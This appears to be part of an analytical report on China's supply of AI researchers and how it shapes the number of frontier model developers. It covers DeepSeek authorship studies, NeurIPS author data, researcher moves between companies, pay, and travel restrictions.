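| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
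| Careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any affiliation in the United States | 49 | 80 |
| Key Team members with China-only careers | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |

On this evidence, more than half of the authors with known affiliations had never studied or worked outside China. In the first study, 197 of the 201 authors had been at a Chinese institution at some point. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes accounted for 53 authors, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua for 16. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China by 2026.

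So a company that trains models close to the frontier can recruit much of its staff from the domestic pipeline. This conclusion would probably hold after any reasonable correction to the data, but the more detailed findings are less certain.

### Weaknesses of the method

The length of an author list is a poor measure of how many researchers a lab has. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 annotated data and 17 worked on business and compliance. The paper on R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, lists 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors. The number of elite researchers at DeepSeek is probably much closer to 18 or 31 than to 356.

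The 2026 update also has no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. The domestic share would be 65 per cent if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41 per cent if none had. The higher end is more likely, because the ten authors in the first study who had a profile but no affiliation averaged only 4.4 works and 8.6 citations. They were probably beginners, and a beginner at a company in Hangzhou is less likely to have worked abroad. However, OpenAlex can overstate the domestic share because it records only affiliations that come with a publication. An author who took a master's degree in Singapore without publishing anything would count as never having left China.

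The rise in median citations from 249 to 681 isn't good evidence that the researchers improved. Each author of a paper receives credit for all of its citations, so a DeepSeek paper cited 400 times would add 400 to the total of every listed author, including the people who annotated data. The Hoover Institution update attributes part of the increase to how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's work. This problem affects the first study less, since Zegart and Johnston collected its data in February 2025, only weeks after R1 came out.

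A more serious problem is that a catalogue can easily merge two people into one profile, because many different Chinese names have the same spelling in Latin letters. The 2025 study lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, which seems unlikely because he built a hedge fund in China. One Key Team member is listed at Pharmaron, a drug research company, and another at Hoshi University, a pharmaceutical school in Tokyo. The American institutions in the data include Pfizer, FuelCell Energy and several hospitals.

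The publication counts look wrong too. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek hired recent graduates from Chinese universities. Zegart and Johnston reject the idea that the company succeeded with inexperienced people, and point to the Key Team's citations. But the median member of that team had 51 publications, a very high number for someone a few years out of university. Some members may have had long careers, but it seems more likely that many of the publications counted were written by other people with the same names. If so, the data can't be used to refute Liang.

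### How much of the top trained abroad

Only 10 of the 31 Key Team members had careers entirely in China, compared with about 17 expected if the team were drawn at random from the authors with known affiliations. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are also the most cited group in the pool. Both findings suggest that DeepSeek has a broad base of people trained in China and a smaller group at the top who trained partly abroad.

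Merged profiles, however, would also produce this pattern. Suppose a DeepSeek engineer with 300 citations has never left China and shares a name with a chemist in Texas who has 6,000. If a catalogue merged their profiles, it would show one researcher with 6,300 citations and an American career. Every mistake of this kind raises both the number of authors with foreign experience and their average citations. It also makes the share of purely domestic careers look too small, so the main finding of the two studies is safer than the finding about top researchers.

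The Key Team's figures give a rough idea of how unstable the records are. The team has 31 members in both studies, and they should be the same people, because anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five. Yet 14 of them had China-only careers in the first study and 10 in the second. At least four people therefore gained a foreign affiliation in the records within about a year, while still appearing on DeepSeek's papers. A change in OpenAlex is a more natural explanation than four moves abroad. The team's median citations before the update also differ, from 501 in the first study to roughly 700 in the second.

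The average of 4,108 citations can also mislead because a few famous people can pull an average far above what is typical. In the 2025 study, authors with American ties had an average of about 2,200 citations but a median of only 565, compared with a median of 249 for all authors. That gap of a little more than two to one is still substantial, but it is much smaller than comparing the average of 4,108 with the pool's median of 681 would suggest.

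Even accurate records of time abroad would cover different kinds of experience. Of the 49 authors with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent a single year in the United States, which could be a student exchange or a research visit. Nine had stayed for five years or more. Only eight of the 14 Key Team members with foreign experience had been in the United States. Some of the listed posts, such as those at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, are what one would expect of good AI researchers, so the whole pattern shouldn't be dismissed as an error. DeepSeek's core probably does have more foreign experience than the rest of its staff, but the evidence doesn't show that the core depended on that experience or that the company would have failed without it.

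A comparison with OpenAI gives a somewhat different view of the top. The 265 people credited on the safety report for OpenAI's o1 model had an average of 4,403 citations, against 1,554 for DeepSeek's Key Team and 1,059 for all DeepSeek authors. Their median was only 338. Zegart and Johnston see an advantage for DeepSeek in this, because its experience was more evenly spread. If a few people matter far more than the rest, though, the average is the more relevant number, and OpenAI had more very highly cited people. (Citations reward work that other academics use, so they may undervalue an engineer who keeps 10,000 chips running.)

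### Authors at the largest AI conference

DeepSeek is only one company, and it may have hired unusually well. For a wider view, researchers count the authors at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference, which accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submitted papers. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, describes the best-known series of such counts, which recorded where leading researchers came from, where they worked and what careers they had followed. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two successors have since applied its method to that year's conference.

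The larger study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, which used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. *The Economist* conducted the other, using a random sample of 600 papers with nearly 4,000 authors, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. Both define a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

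| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie) | 2025 (*The Economist*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% | 51% |
| Work in China | | 27% | 41% | about 37% |
| Work in the United States | | 46% | 34% | |
| Chinese graduates who are in China | 30% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

Segye Ilbo's *연구 지휘권·제조 공급망까지… 해외 인재 끌어당기는 中* reports MacroPolo's 2019 figure for first degrees and the upper figure for 2022. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* gives the 30 and 68 per cent in the last row, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives the 37 per cent.

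The two counts for 2025 differ by six percentage points on first degrees. Carnegie's count is larger, but it depends on authors who keep an orderly public profile of their education and employment, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* points out. If Chinese authors are more likely to keep such a profile, they will be over-represented. A random sample of papers avoids some of this bias, so the lower figures may be closer to the truth. Either way, China's share has grown very quickly, and more of these authors now work there than in any other country.

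The absolute growth is even larger because the conference has expanded. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022. If the traced authors were typical, about 2,600 authors worked in China that year and about 10,500 did in 2025, a fourfold increase. The raw counts in the Hindustan Times article cover only the traced authors. About 4,100 of them worked in China, and 97 per cent of those took their first degree there. About 3,500 worked in the United States, and 34 per cent of those had an American first degree.

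The number of graduates from China's universities explains much of this. China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). China has more than four times as many people, so the United States produced slightly more of these graduates per head. But the number of laboratories a country can staff depends more on its total number of graduates than on the number per head.

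Broader counts of researchers are almost useless for comparing the two countries. The same 凤凰网 article gives Digital Science's figures of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. An earlier report has a nearly identical Chinese total, 52,000, but its American total, as given by 网易, is more than 63,000. China's workforce is therefore more than three times the size of America's by the first count but smaller by the second. The difference must come from who is counted as an AI researcher.

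The earlier report better shows where people work. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists 3,453 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 2,667 at Tsinghua, but only 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba. Google had 2,569 and Microsoft 2,461, about three times as many in total as the two Chinese companies. By this count, a larger share of China's pool than of America's worked in universities and institutes, where few people get to train a frontier model.

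### Staying, leaving and returning

Training more researchers and keeping a larger share of them contributed about equally to the rise in China's share of the conference's authors, according to a rough calculation from Carnegie's figures. In 2022 China produced 46 per cent of the authors and kept 57 per cent of those, or about 26 per cent of the world's total. In 2025 it produced 57 per cent and kept 69 per cent of those, or about 39 per cent of the total. If only the share it produced had changed, the result would have been about 32 per cent, the same as if only the share it kept had changed.

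The Carnegie Endowment suggests that retention has improved because graduates find work more easily in China's growing AI industry and because American visa rules have made it harder for them to leave, especially for postgraduate students in science and engineering. The first reason complicates the argument that China has many AI developers because it has many researchers. If young researchers stay because many companies want to hire them, the number of companies is both a cause and a result of the large pool of researchers.

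The timing fits fairly well with the argument that scarce talent limits the number of AI developers. The share of NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022, before the rush of models began in 2023. China's wider AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024. Founders who wanted to train a model in the spring of 2023 could therefore hire from a pool that had been growing for years. That growth may have made it possible for so many developers to enter the field, but the timing doesn't show that it caused them to.

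A careers adviser at Tsinghua told the *Financial Times* that about 20 per cent of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from about 50 per cent before the pandemic, Segye Ilbo reports. This is one official's estimate for one university, but it agrees with the conference data and with *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), which claims that the movement of AI experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle.

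By contrast, Chinese researchers who have already settled in the United States tend to stay. MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference included Chinese researchers working in the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) checked whether they had gone home. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that of 100 such researchers, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere.

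The DeepSeek studies, in which 70.3 per cent of mobile authors ended up in China, seem to contradict this only because Zegart and Johnston began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Researchers who stayed at Google or OpenAI don't appear on those papers, so the 70.3 per cent doesn't measure how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to return. The ten in 100 is much better evidence of that, although it covers people who were established by 2019 and stops in 2025.

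People who leave China today may return more often. VnEconomy reports that, by *The Economist*'s count, the rate of return from abroad rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Three headhunters told the *Financial Times* in April 2026 that they had helped some 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Their figures leave out everyone who moved without their help, and could have grown because the headhunters won more clients.

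Thirty people add very little to a pool of more than 10,000 conference authors, but they could matter a great deal at the top, where Zuckerberg estimates that a core team numbers only 50 to 100. Yet China still loses more researchers than it gains. In Carnegie's 2025 sample, its net loss was 1,729 people, while the United States gained 2,145. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, there were 30 with a Chinese first degree working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

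### How many of them are elite

The Carnegie Endowment calls all NeurIPS authors elite. By that definition, the world has at least 25,000 elite researchers, more than 25 times Naveen Rao's estimate of the number of people who could build a new frontier model. A NeurIPS paper can be about medical images or the theory of learning, and its authors may include a student who ran one experiment. Students make up 47 per cent of AI researchers in China and 30 per cent in the West, according to Digital Science figures reported by La Nación. NeurIPS authorship therefore indicates skill somewhere between competent and elite, and China's lead in authors doesn't show whether it has more of the very best researchers.

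Older data suggest that China's position used to be weaker at the highest levels of research. MacroPolo (2019) divided the papers of the 2018 conference by quality and found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25 per cent of the work in the upper tier but only about 9 per cent of the most elite work. Citations for 2015 to 2024 are consistent with this. According to a report described by 网易, American institutions had 35,117 papers and 2.28 million citations, or about 65 per paper, while Chinese institutions had 31,694 papers and 949,000 citations, or about 30 per paper. Part of that gap must exist because Chinese output grew later, so its papers have had less time to collect citations.

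The gap has probably narrowed since. In 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China than in America or Europe, and a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the conference's top papers. Peking University replaced Google as the institution with the most authors. But CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* reports that the San Francisco area still has the densest concentration of elite researchers, and many of them are Chinese. About 35 per cent of the authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, roughly the same share as have one from America.

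The conference figures allow a better guess at how many of Rao's 1,000 people are in China. If they were spread across countries in the same proportions as NeurIPS authors, China would have 410, enough for four to eight core teams. If China's share of the very best were only half its share of conference authors, it would have 205, enough for two to four teams. The middle count of four Chinese contenders fits either assumption. The generous count of ten would require between one in 20 and one in ten of the NeurIPS authors working in China to be capable of building a frontier model.

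Chinese companies behave as if top AI researchers are scarce. In April 2026 DeepSeek was trying to raise outside money at a valuation of $20 billion, though it wasn't short of cash. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that DeepSeek wanted to persuade its researchers to stay when laboratories with higher valuations tried to hire them. DeepSeek would have had little reason to do that if it could easily replace its best people with new graduates.

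## How researchers' moves create, strengthen and weaken contenders

Researchers who leave a company such as DeepSeek can change the competition in three ways. They may found a company that trains its own base models. An established company may become a contender by hiring one of them to lead its AI work. Or an existing contender may poach them, which moves ability between contenders but usually leaves their number unchanged.

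Poaching can still raise the number of contenders if the company that loses people has more than it needs. Suppose a contender needs 50 core researchers, the lower of Mark Zuckerberg's two figures, and three companies have 120, 60 and 30, so two of them are contenders. If the smallest hires 20 people from the largest, the companies have 100, 60 and 50, and all three are contenders. If it hires the 20 from the middle company instead, they have 120, 40 and 50, and there are still two contenders.

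A deep pool of competent researchers mainly helps founders, who have to staff a whole company within months, and newly hired leaders, who need a team that can carry out a plan. Hiring a leader takes the fewest elite researchers, since one may be enough to direct many competent ones, so it is a likely way to add contenders in a country with many competent researchers and few elite ones. A deep pool also makes poaching less necessary, because a company has no reason to pay extra for a rival's researcher if it can find an equally good one elsewhere. Poaching also does less damage, because the company that lost somebody can find a replacement.

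### Where the founders came from

The five best-known start-ups that still train competitive base models have very different origins.

| Company | Start | Founder or founding group | Kind of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | June 2019 | A group at Tsinghua University | University laboratory |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | Yan Junjie, from the computer-vision company SenseTime | Earlier Chinese AI company |
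| Moonshot | April 2023 | Yang Zhilin, who had studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon | University research, partly abroad |
| StepFun | April 2023 | Jiang Daxin, a former vice-president at Microsoft | Foreign technology company |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Trading firm |

If the talent-scarcity argument is right, new contenders should form around elite researchers who leave older ones. None of these five began that way, but few Chinese companies had large language models, so founders had few such companies to leave. The founders came from neighbouring fields. Three of the companies started within about a year after ChatGPT's release, while Zhipu and MiniMax already existed. The timing of those three fits the view that the pool of researchers made entry possible and something else prompted it.

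DeepSeek differs from the other developers because it began with a rich owner. The South China Morning Post's *Liang Wenfeng* describes him as a Zhejiang University graduate with a background in electronic engineering and computer vision, whose hedge fund already used AI to trade. That fund financed DeepSeek, which refused outside investors until 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. A founder without such a fund would have had to persuade investors first, however good the researchers were.

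### Companies that hired a leader

Xiaomi is the clearest example of a company that may have become a contender by hiring a research leader. Luo Fuli worked at Alibaba and then at DeepSeek, where she helped develop the V2 model. In November 2025, VietTimes reports, she moved to Xiaomi to run the team behind its MiMo models, and in September 2026 Xiaomi promoted her to its highest internal rank. GMT8 Press' *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* also calls her a key contributor to DeepSeek's V3 and reports that Xiaomi's models have since beaten DeepSeek's on several tests.

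Xiaomi reached the leading group of Chinese developers within a year of hiring one experienced leader, if the Artificial Analysis index is a better guide to its standing than SuperCLUE, where it ranked much lower. Xiaomi also had its own money and engineers, so the timing doesn't show how much she contributed to the improvement.

Tencent and ByteDance already had models when they hired leaders from American laboratories. Yao Shunyu earned his doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024, where he worked on agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Tencent announced in December 2025 that it had hired him as chief AI scientist, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). In July 2026, Tencent merged its language-model department with its department for images, video and sound and put him in charge,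 according to VietTimes. Tencent's Hy4 came close to Alibaba's best model on the SuperCLUE benchmark in November, but Tencent had also hired about 30 people from ByteDance in the meantime, so Yao's work may not be the only reason for the result.

Wu Yonghui joined Google in 2008 and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he helped develop the Gemini models. According to VietTimes, he moved to ByteDance in February 2025 to lead Seed, the division that develops its base models. Some 21 months later, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro ranked only in the middle of the Chinese models on SuperCLUE. Perhaps ByteDance cares more about Doubao's hundreds of millions of users than about difficult tests. But if an experienced leader were what a large company mainly lacked, Seed should have moved further ahead of its Chinese rivals by now.

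Wu and Yao learned to build frontier models abroad, but VietTimes presents Luo as a product of competition among Chinese companies. So China can develop people at home whom a large company trusts to lead its base-model work, even if companies still recruit some of their leaders from America.

### Poaching among existing contenders

Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance is the best-documented case of poaching. He received his doctorate from Sun Yat-sen University in 2023, joined DeepSeek that year and became a core contributor to its reasoning model R1. He left in March 2026 and was on ByteDance's Seed team by mid-April, according to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026), which draws on an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost.

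Money was probably not Guo's only reason for leaving. TMTPost's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* ("DeepSeek hands its product department to a quantitative trader") says that he wanted to work on agents, which had low priority at DeepSeek, and that ByteDance offered him ample resources to do so. In October DeepSeek created a product department that includes its agent software. The department's head, Cui Tianyi, had spent almost nine years in quantitative trading, so DeepSeek filled the gap without hiring a star from a rival laboratory.

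By then DeepSeek had lost both Luo and Guo, yet in November it still ranked second among Chinese developers on SuperCLUE. This is evidence against the prediction that a laboratory falls behind when it loses a few key people, but it is weak because two people are not many and DeepSeek's later models build on methods they had helped develop.

ByteDance has lost many more people. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed within a year. About 30 of them went to Tencent, many to work on the systems that store data and run training, and a smaller group went to Alibaba. Tencent lost people too, including Pang Tianyu, who resigned in November after being hired from a laboratory in Singapore in February 2026.

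ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all trained base models before these moves and still do, so the moves changed their relative strength but not the number of developers. Seed may have been large enough to lose 30 people to Tencent without much harm, like the company with 120 researchers in the example, but we can't confirm this from ByteDance's ranking alone.

A partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent, whom ChinaTechNews identifies only as Allen, says that Moonshot and DeepSeek keep their staff much better than the large companies do. He calls core departures from DeepSeek rare, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of Luo and Guo or the GMT8 Press report that several prominent researchers had left. If he is right about the general pattern, the two most stable laboratories are also the two highest-ranked Chinese developers on SuperCLUE. Stable teams may build better models, or researchers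 may prefer to stay where the models are good.

### Researchers who left to found companies

Lin Junyang had been technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models since 2022. He announced his resignation on X in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Mint's *Alibaba Qwen tech lead Junyang Lin quits in surprise resignation*. World Journal's *阿里千問前負責人創業新賽道 估值20億美元開啟融資* reports that people inside Alibaba told Chinese media that the company wanted to bring in more technical staff and change his responsibilities, but he refused. OhmyNews reports more specifically that Alibaba planned to divide the Qwen team into separate units for each stage of training and each type of data, and that Lin resigned the day after he heard of it.

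Limited computing power may also have contributed to Lin's departure. In January he had complained that OpenAI could devote a great deal of computing power to research on future models, while serving customers left Alibaba "stretched thin". But neither account of his departure mentions chips or pay.

In August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a company in Shanghai. The investment firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG reportedly put in $100 million each and Tencent $20 million (Fung, *Former Alibaba Qwen AI model leader founds new AI company*). TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the first round valued the company at $2 billion and a second at $5 billion.

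Yet Pragmatik may never count as a contender. City News Service's *A Shanghai Coup* says that Lin wants to train agents together with the environments in which they act, instead of building ever-larger base models. Other prominent researchers who left their companies made similar choices. OhmyNews reports that Wang Yunhe, who had led Huawei's Pangu models, started an agent company because he believed that the contest over base models was almost finished and that applications would be worth more. Gu Quanquan, who had led ByteDance's work on AI for science, left in June. ChinaTechNews reports that former ByteDance leaders have mostly avoided general base models, and Allen estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on training them.

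The departures of 2026 produced well-funded start-ups but, as far as anyone can yet tell, no new contender. Lin could probably have hired a core team, since World Journal reports that he had recruited people from ByteDance, Tencent and abroad before the company had a product. If elite founders with willing investors still choose other work, a shortage of researchers is probably not the only thing keeping new developers from competing in base models.

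When Lin left, Alibaba also lost the head of Qwen's post-training (adapting a base model after its main training). Nobody knows how good Qwen would have been if both had stayed, but in November Alibaba was still among the leading Chinese developers.

### What very high pay shows

Guo's move became famous for a pay figure of 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year. Yicai Global (2026) reports that Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied the figure. He said that everyone in Seed's technical team had the same pay structure, which combines cash with options on shares in ByteDance and in Doubao.

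LatePost and Li disagree about what ByteDance promised, but much less about what the options might one day be worth. etnet's *【ＡＩ】抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節* explains that LatePost had not described a fixed salary. LatePost's sources expected Guo's total gain over four years to reach several hundred million yuan if Doubao shares kept rising, an average of nearly 100 million a year. Li rejected the report, but also said that some Seed staff could make several hundred million yuan in four years if the business did very well.

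Less spectacular figures give a better idea of the market.

| Person or group | Yearly pay in yuan |
|---|---|
| A Tsinghua doctoral student, who refused the offer | 800,000 |
| Average for AI scientists and team leaders, early 2026 | about 1.6 million |
| Core specialists with three to five years' experience at Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot | 10 million or more |
| Least that would tempt a senior DeepSeek researcher to move | 20 million |
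| Guo, as reported and disputed | nearly 100 million on average |

The first two figures come from 최 (2026) on the Korean news site Newspim, and the next two from ChinaTechNews. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 10 million includes shares while the average is a monthly wage multiplied by twelve. Even so, a core specialist seems to earn at least six times the average for AI scientists and more than twelve times what the student turned down. If competent graduates could do the same work, companies would hire several of them instead. The gap therefore suggests that China is short of elite researchers but not of competent ones.

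Competent AI researchers are also expensive. The student turned down 800,000 yuan as far too low for the current market, and 최 reports that the industry expects the shortage of AI specialists to last at least three more years. Ordinary programmers are faring worse, and many are moving from large technology companies to smaller ones and to traditional manufacturers.

A company that spends heavily on computing also has reason to offer a researcher very high pay even if they are only a little better than the next candidate. OhmyNews puts ByteDance's expansion of AI investment at 200 billion yuan. A researcher who made that investment 0.05 per cent more productive would be worth 100 million yuan.

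Companies may instead be paying for what recruits know about their rivals, such as which data worked, which experiments failed and what the next model will be able to do. That knowledge soon goes out of date, so a company that mainly wanted secrets would pay a large sum at the start and have little reason to keep the recruit for years. It would also pay less for a second person from the same team, and least for people from laboratories that publish their methods.

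Guo's case fits this explanation badly. ByteDance staff earn the right to their options over four years, so the largest rewards go to people who stay. DeepSeek publishes its models and long technical papers, yet its senior researchers are among the most expensive to hire. Papers leave out a good deal, including most failed experiments, so a DeepSeek researcher still knows things that rivals don't. But ability seems to explain four years of high pay better than that knowledge does.

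Tencent's recruitment of about 30 people from Seed is harder to interpret. In VietTimes's view, Tencent wanted the experience of people who had built ByteDance's training systems. A company could learn most of a rival's secrets from two or three recruits, so hiring so many suggests that Tencent wanted people to do the work. But the recruits learned most of their skills at ByteDance, so the two motives are hard to separate.

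ChinaTechNews reports that companies now look almost exclusively for graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading AI laboratory and completed whole projects there under commercial pressure. Universities can't supply this experience by training more students, but the shortage of people who have it should ease as more laboratories train large models.

### Why 01.AI and Baichuan withdrew

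Two of the six start-ups that investors once valued most highly have stopped competing to build general base models. Caixin reports that 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee founded, stopped training base models in mid-2024 and turned to products for particular industries, such as gaming and legal services. Baichuan, whose founder Wang Xiaochuan had run the search company Sogou, began to cut its base-model spending at the end of 2024 to focus on healthcare.

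The known sequence of events suggests that a loss of researchers did not cause these exits, because the exits seem to have come first. KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring* places a wave of reorganisations and departures at the leading start-ups after DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024 and R1 in January 2025. 01.AI had changed course months before. The order is less clear for Baichuan, which made its decision at about the time V3 came out, and some important people could have left either company earlier without attracting much notice.

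Unhappy staff were also common at the companies that kept competing. KrASIA reports that in July 2025 about 41 per cent of staff across the six start-ups had marked themselves on the job platform Maimai as open to new opportunities. Four of the six continued to train base models. ByteDance later lost nearly 70 specialists and Alibaba lost the leader of Qwen, but both are still competing. Large companies can evidently survive departures that might ruin a start-up with little money.

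Caixin attributes the start-ups' change of direction to cost. The start-ups that did not change direction were unprofitable. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million, and both it and MiniMax turned to the stock market for more money. Moonshot's monthly users fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, but it put 80 per cent of its effort into basic research and is now the leading Chinese developer in several rankings.

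The most likely explanation is that 01.AI and Baichuan could not or would not keep paying for computing power and staff, and that researchers who wanted to train large models then had less reason to stay. Scarce talent could still be a cause, because researchers' pay is part of the cost. ChinaTechNews reports that late in 2025 one large company offered core engineers at leading start-ups three times their salary, and that the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. These offers came too late to explain these two exits, but they could contribute to the next one.

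### What slows researchers' movement

Under China's Labour Contract Law, employers can use non-compete agreements to bar former employees from working for a rival for up to two years. The agreements can cover only senior managers, senior technical staff and others with access to secrets, and the employer has to pay compensation during that time. They don't stop everyone. Guo left DeepSeek in March and was at a direct competitor in April, so either he had no agreement, or DeepSeek released him from it or chose not to enforce it.

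DeepSeek attached an anti-poaching condition to its first outside fundraising, GMT8 Press reports. Its investors include Tencent, which has recruited heavily from other developers. If the condition binds Tencent, it could protect DeepSeek from one of its richest rivals, but companies that did not invest could still make offers to DeepSeek's staff.

Stock plans make it expensive to leave. If options vest evenly over four years, someone who resigns after one year gives up three-quarters of them, and a rival has to offer enough to make up for the loss. Semafor reports that ByteDance offers its AI team special stock options to prevent defections. DeepSeek's fundraising served a similar purpose. But a rich rival can pay the difference, and ByteDance lost those 70 specialists despite its special options. Stock plans probably protect large companies from start-ups better than from one another.

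Travel restrictions affect moves abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that in May 2026 government agencies were telling some people in advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before leaving the country. The agencies chose founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country, not by rank alone. The report relies on anonymous sources, who did not know how many people the rules covered. The industry ministry did not respond to questions.

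RB.RU's *Руководство DeepSeek ограничивает зарубежные поездки персонала*, citing The Information, reports that in 2025 DeepSeek's parent company required staff to seek permission for foreign travel and kept some of their passports. By late September 2026 the government had gone further, requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans in cases that threaten industrial or technological security.

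The restrictions don't prevent a researcher from moving from DeepSeek to ByteDance. They may even increase poaching within China, because people who can't easily take a job in California have only Chinese employers to choose from. They should also help China keep its current elite researchers, although The Straits Times warns that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for the list.

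The restrictions could also discourage people from coming back. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at attracting researchers home, but that their returns might now be "one way journeys". Tencent and ByteDance both recruited leaders from American laboratories. A researcher in Yao's or Wu's position today would have to consider that taking such a job might mean asking the government's permission for every later trip abroad.

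## Other explanations for the crowded field

Premise 2 is that the supply of researchers limits the number of developers. At least four other factors may also explain why so many companies in China developed base models. A new company can build on others' published work, train on the answers of stronger models, draw on plentiful money, and sell in a home market where the leading American services are absent.

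In the formula N = min(R/r, C/c, M/m), N is the number of contenders, R, C and M are the researchers, chips and money available, and r, c and m are the amounts one contender needs. Published work and distillation reduce r and c, while investors and a protected market increase M. If N rose while R stayed fixed, the size of the talent pool could not be the cause. Chips need separate treatment because a shortage should reduce the number of contenders.

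### Open models and published methods

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. But fine-tuning Llama doesn't make a company a contender. Contenders gain more from published knowledge, such as designs that others have shown to work.

Mixture-of-experts models, for example, save computation by sending each token through only a few of their many specialised parts. The French company Mistral used the design early, and DeepSeek published an especially effective version in its papers of December 2024 and January 2025. Many Chinese developers now use it, including the food-delivery company Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that this cut the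 computation for training to about a thirty-third of what it would otherwise have been. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so known methods, money and competent engineers enabled Meituan to build a capable model, though not one at the frontier.

Chinese laboratories also ask for less experience than American ones, an average of 1.6 years against 5.5, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). Among postings that stated a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Perhaps people need less experience to apply published methods. But the Chinese government also pushes employers to recruit on campus, and a young industry has few veterans to hire.

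Knowing what works should let a follower skip many experiments, which make up most of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it went on the final training runs of released models. A follower that could skip everything else would spend about a tenth as much. But final runs made up only 12.3 per cent of Zhipu's spending and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's, or about 12 per cent without MiniMax's video models, so both companies still paid for a great deal of experimenting. Three companies are too few to support a general conclusion, and Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs.

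Followers can copy quickly. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American companies have also drawn on Chinese models. Gordon (2026) reports in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that the American start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Meta trained Muse Spark partly with Alibaba's Qwen.

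People can download open models nearly everywhere, but contenders have appeared in only a few countries, which suggests that openness can't fill the field without a deep pool of researchers. Of the 25 best open models on Chatbot Arena in December 2025, 23 were Chinese, one was French and one was American, according to Meinhardt and colleagues' table. The list is a poor measure of the leading American companies, which keep most of their models closed, but it does show that most other countries produced nothing comparable from the same downloads. Open models seem to multiply what an existing pool of researchers can do. This makes the number of contenders harder to predict from the size of the pool, but the pool still matters.

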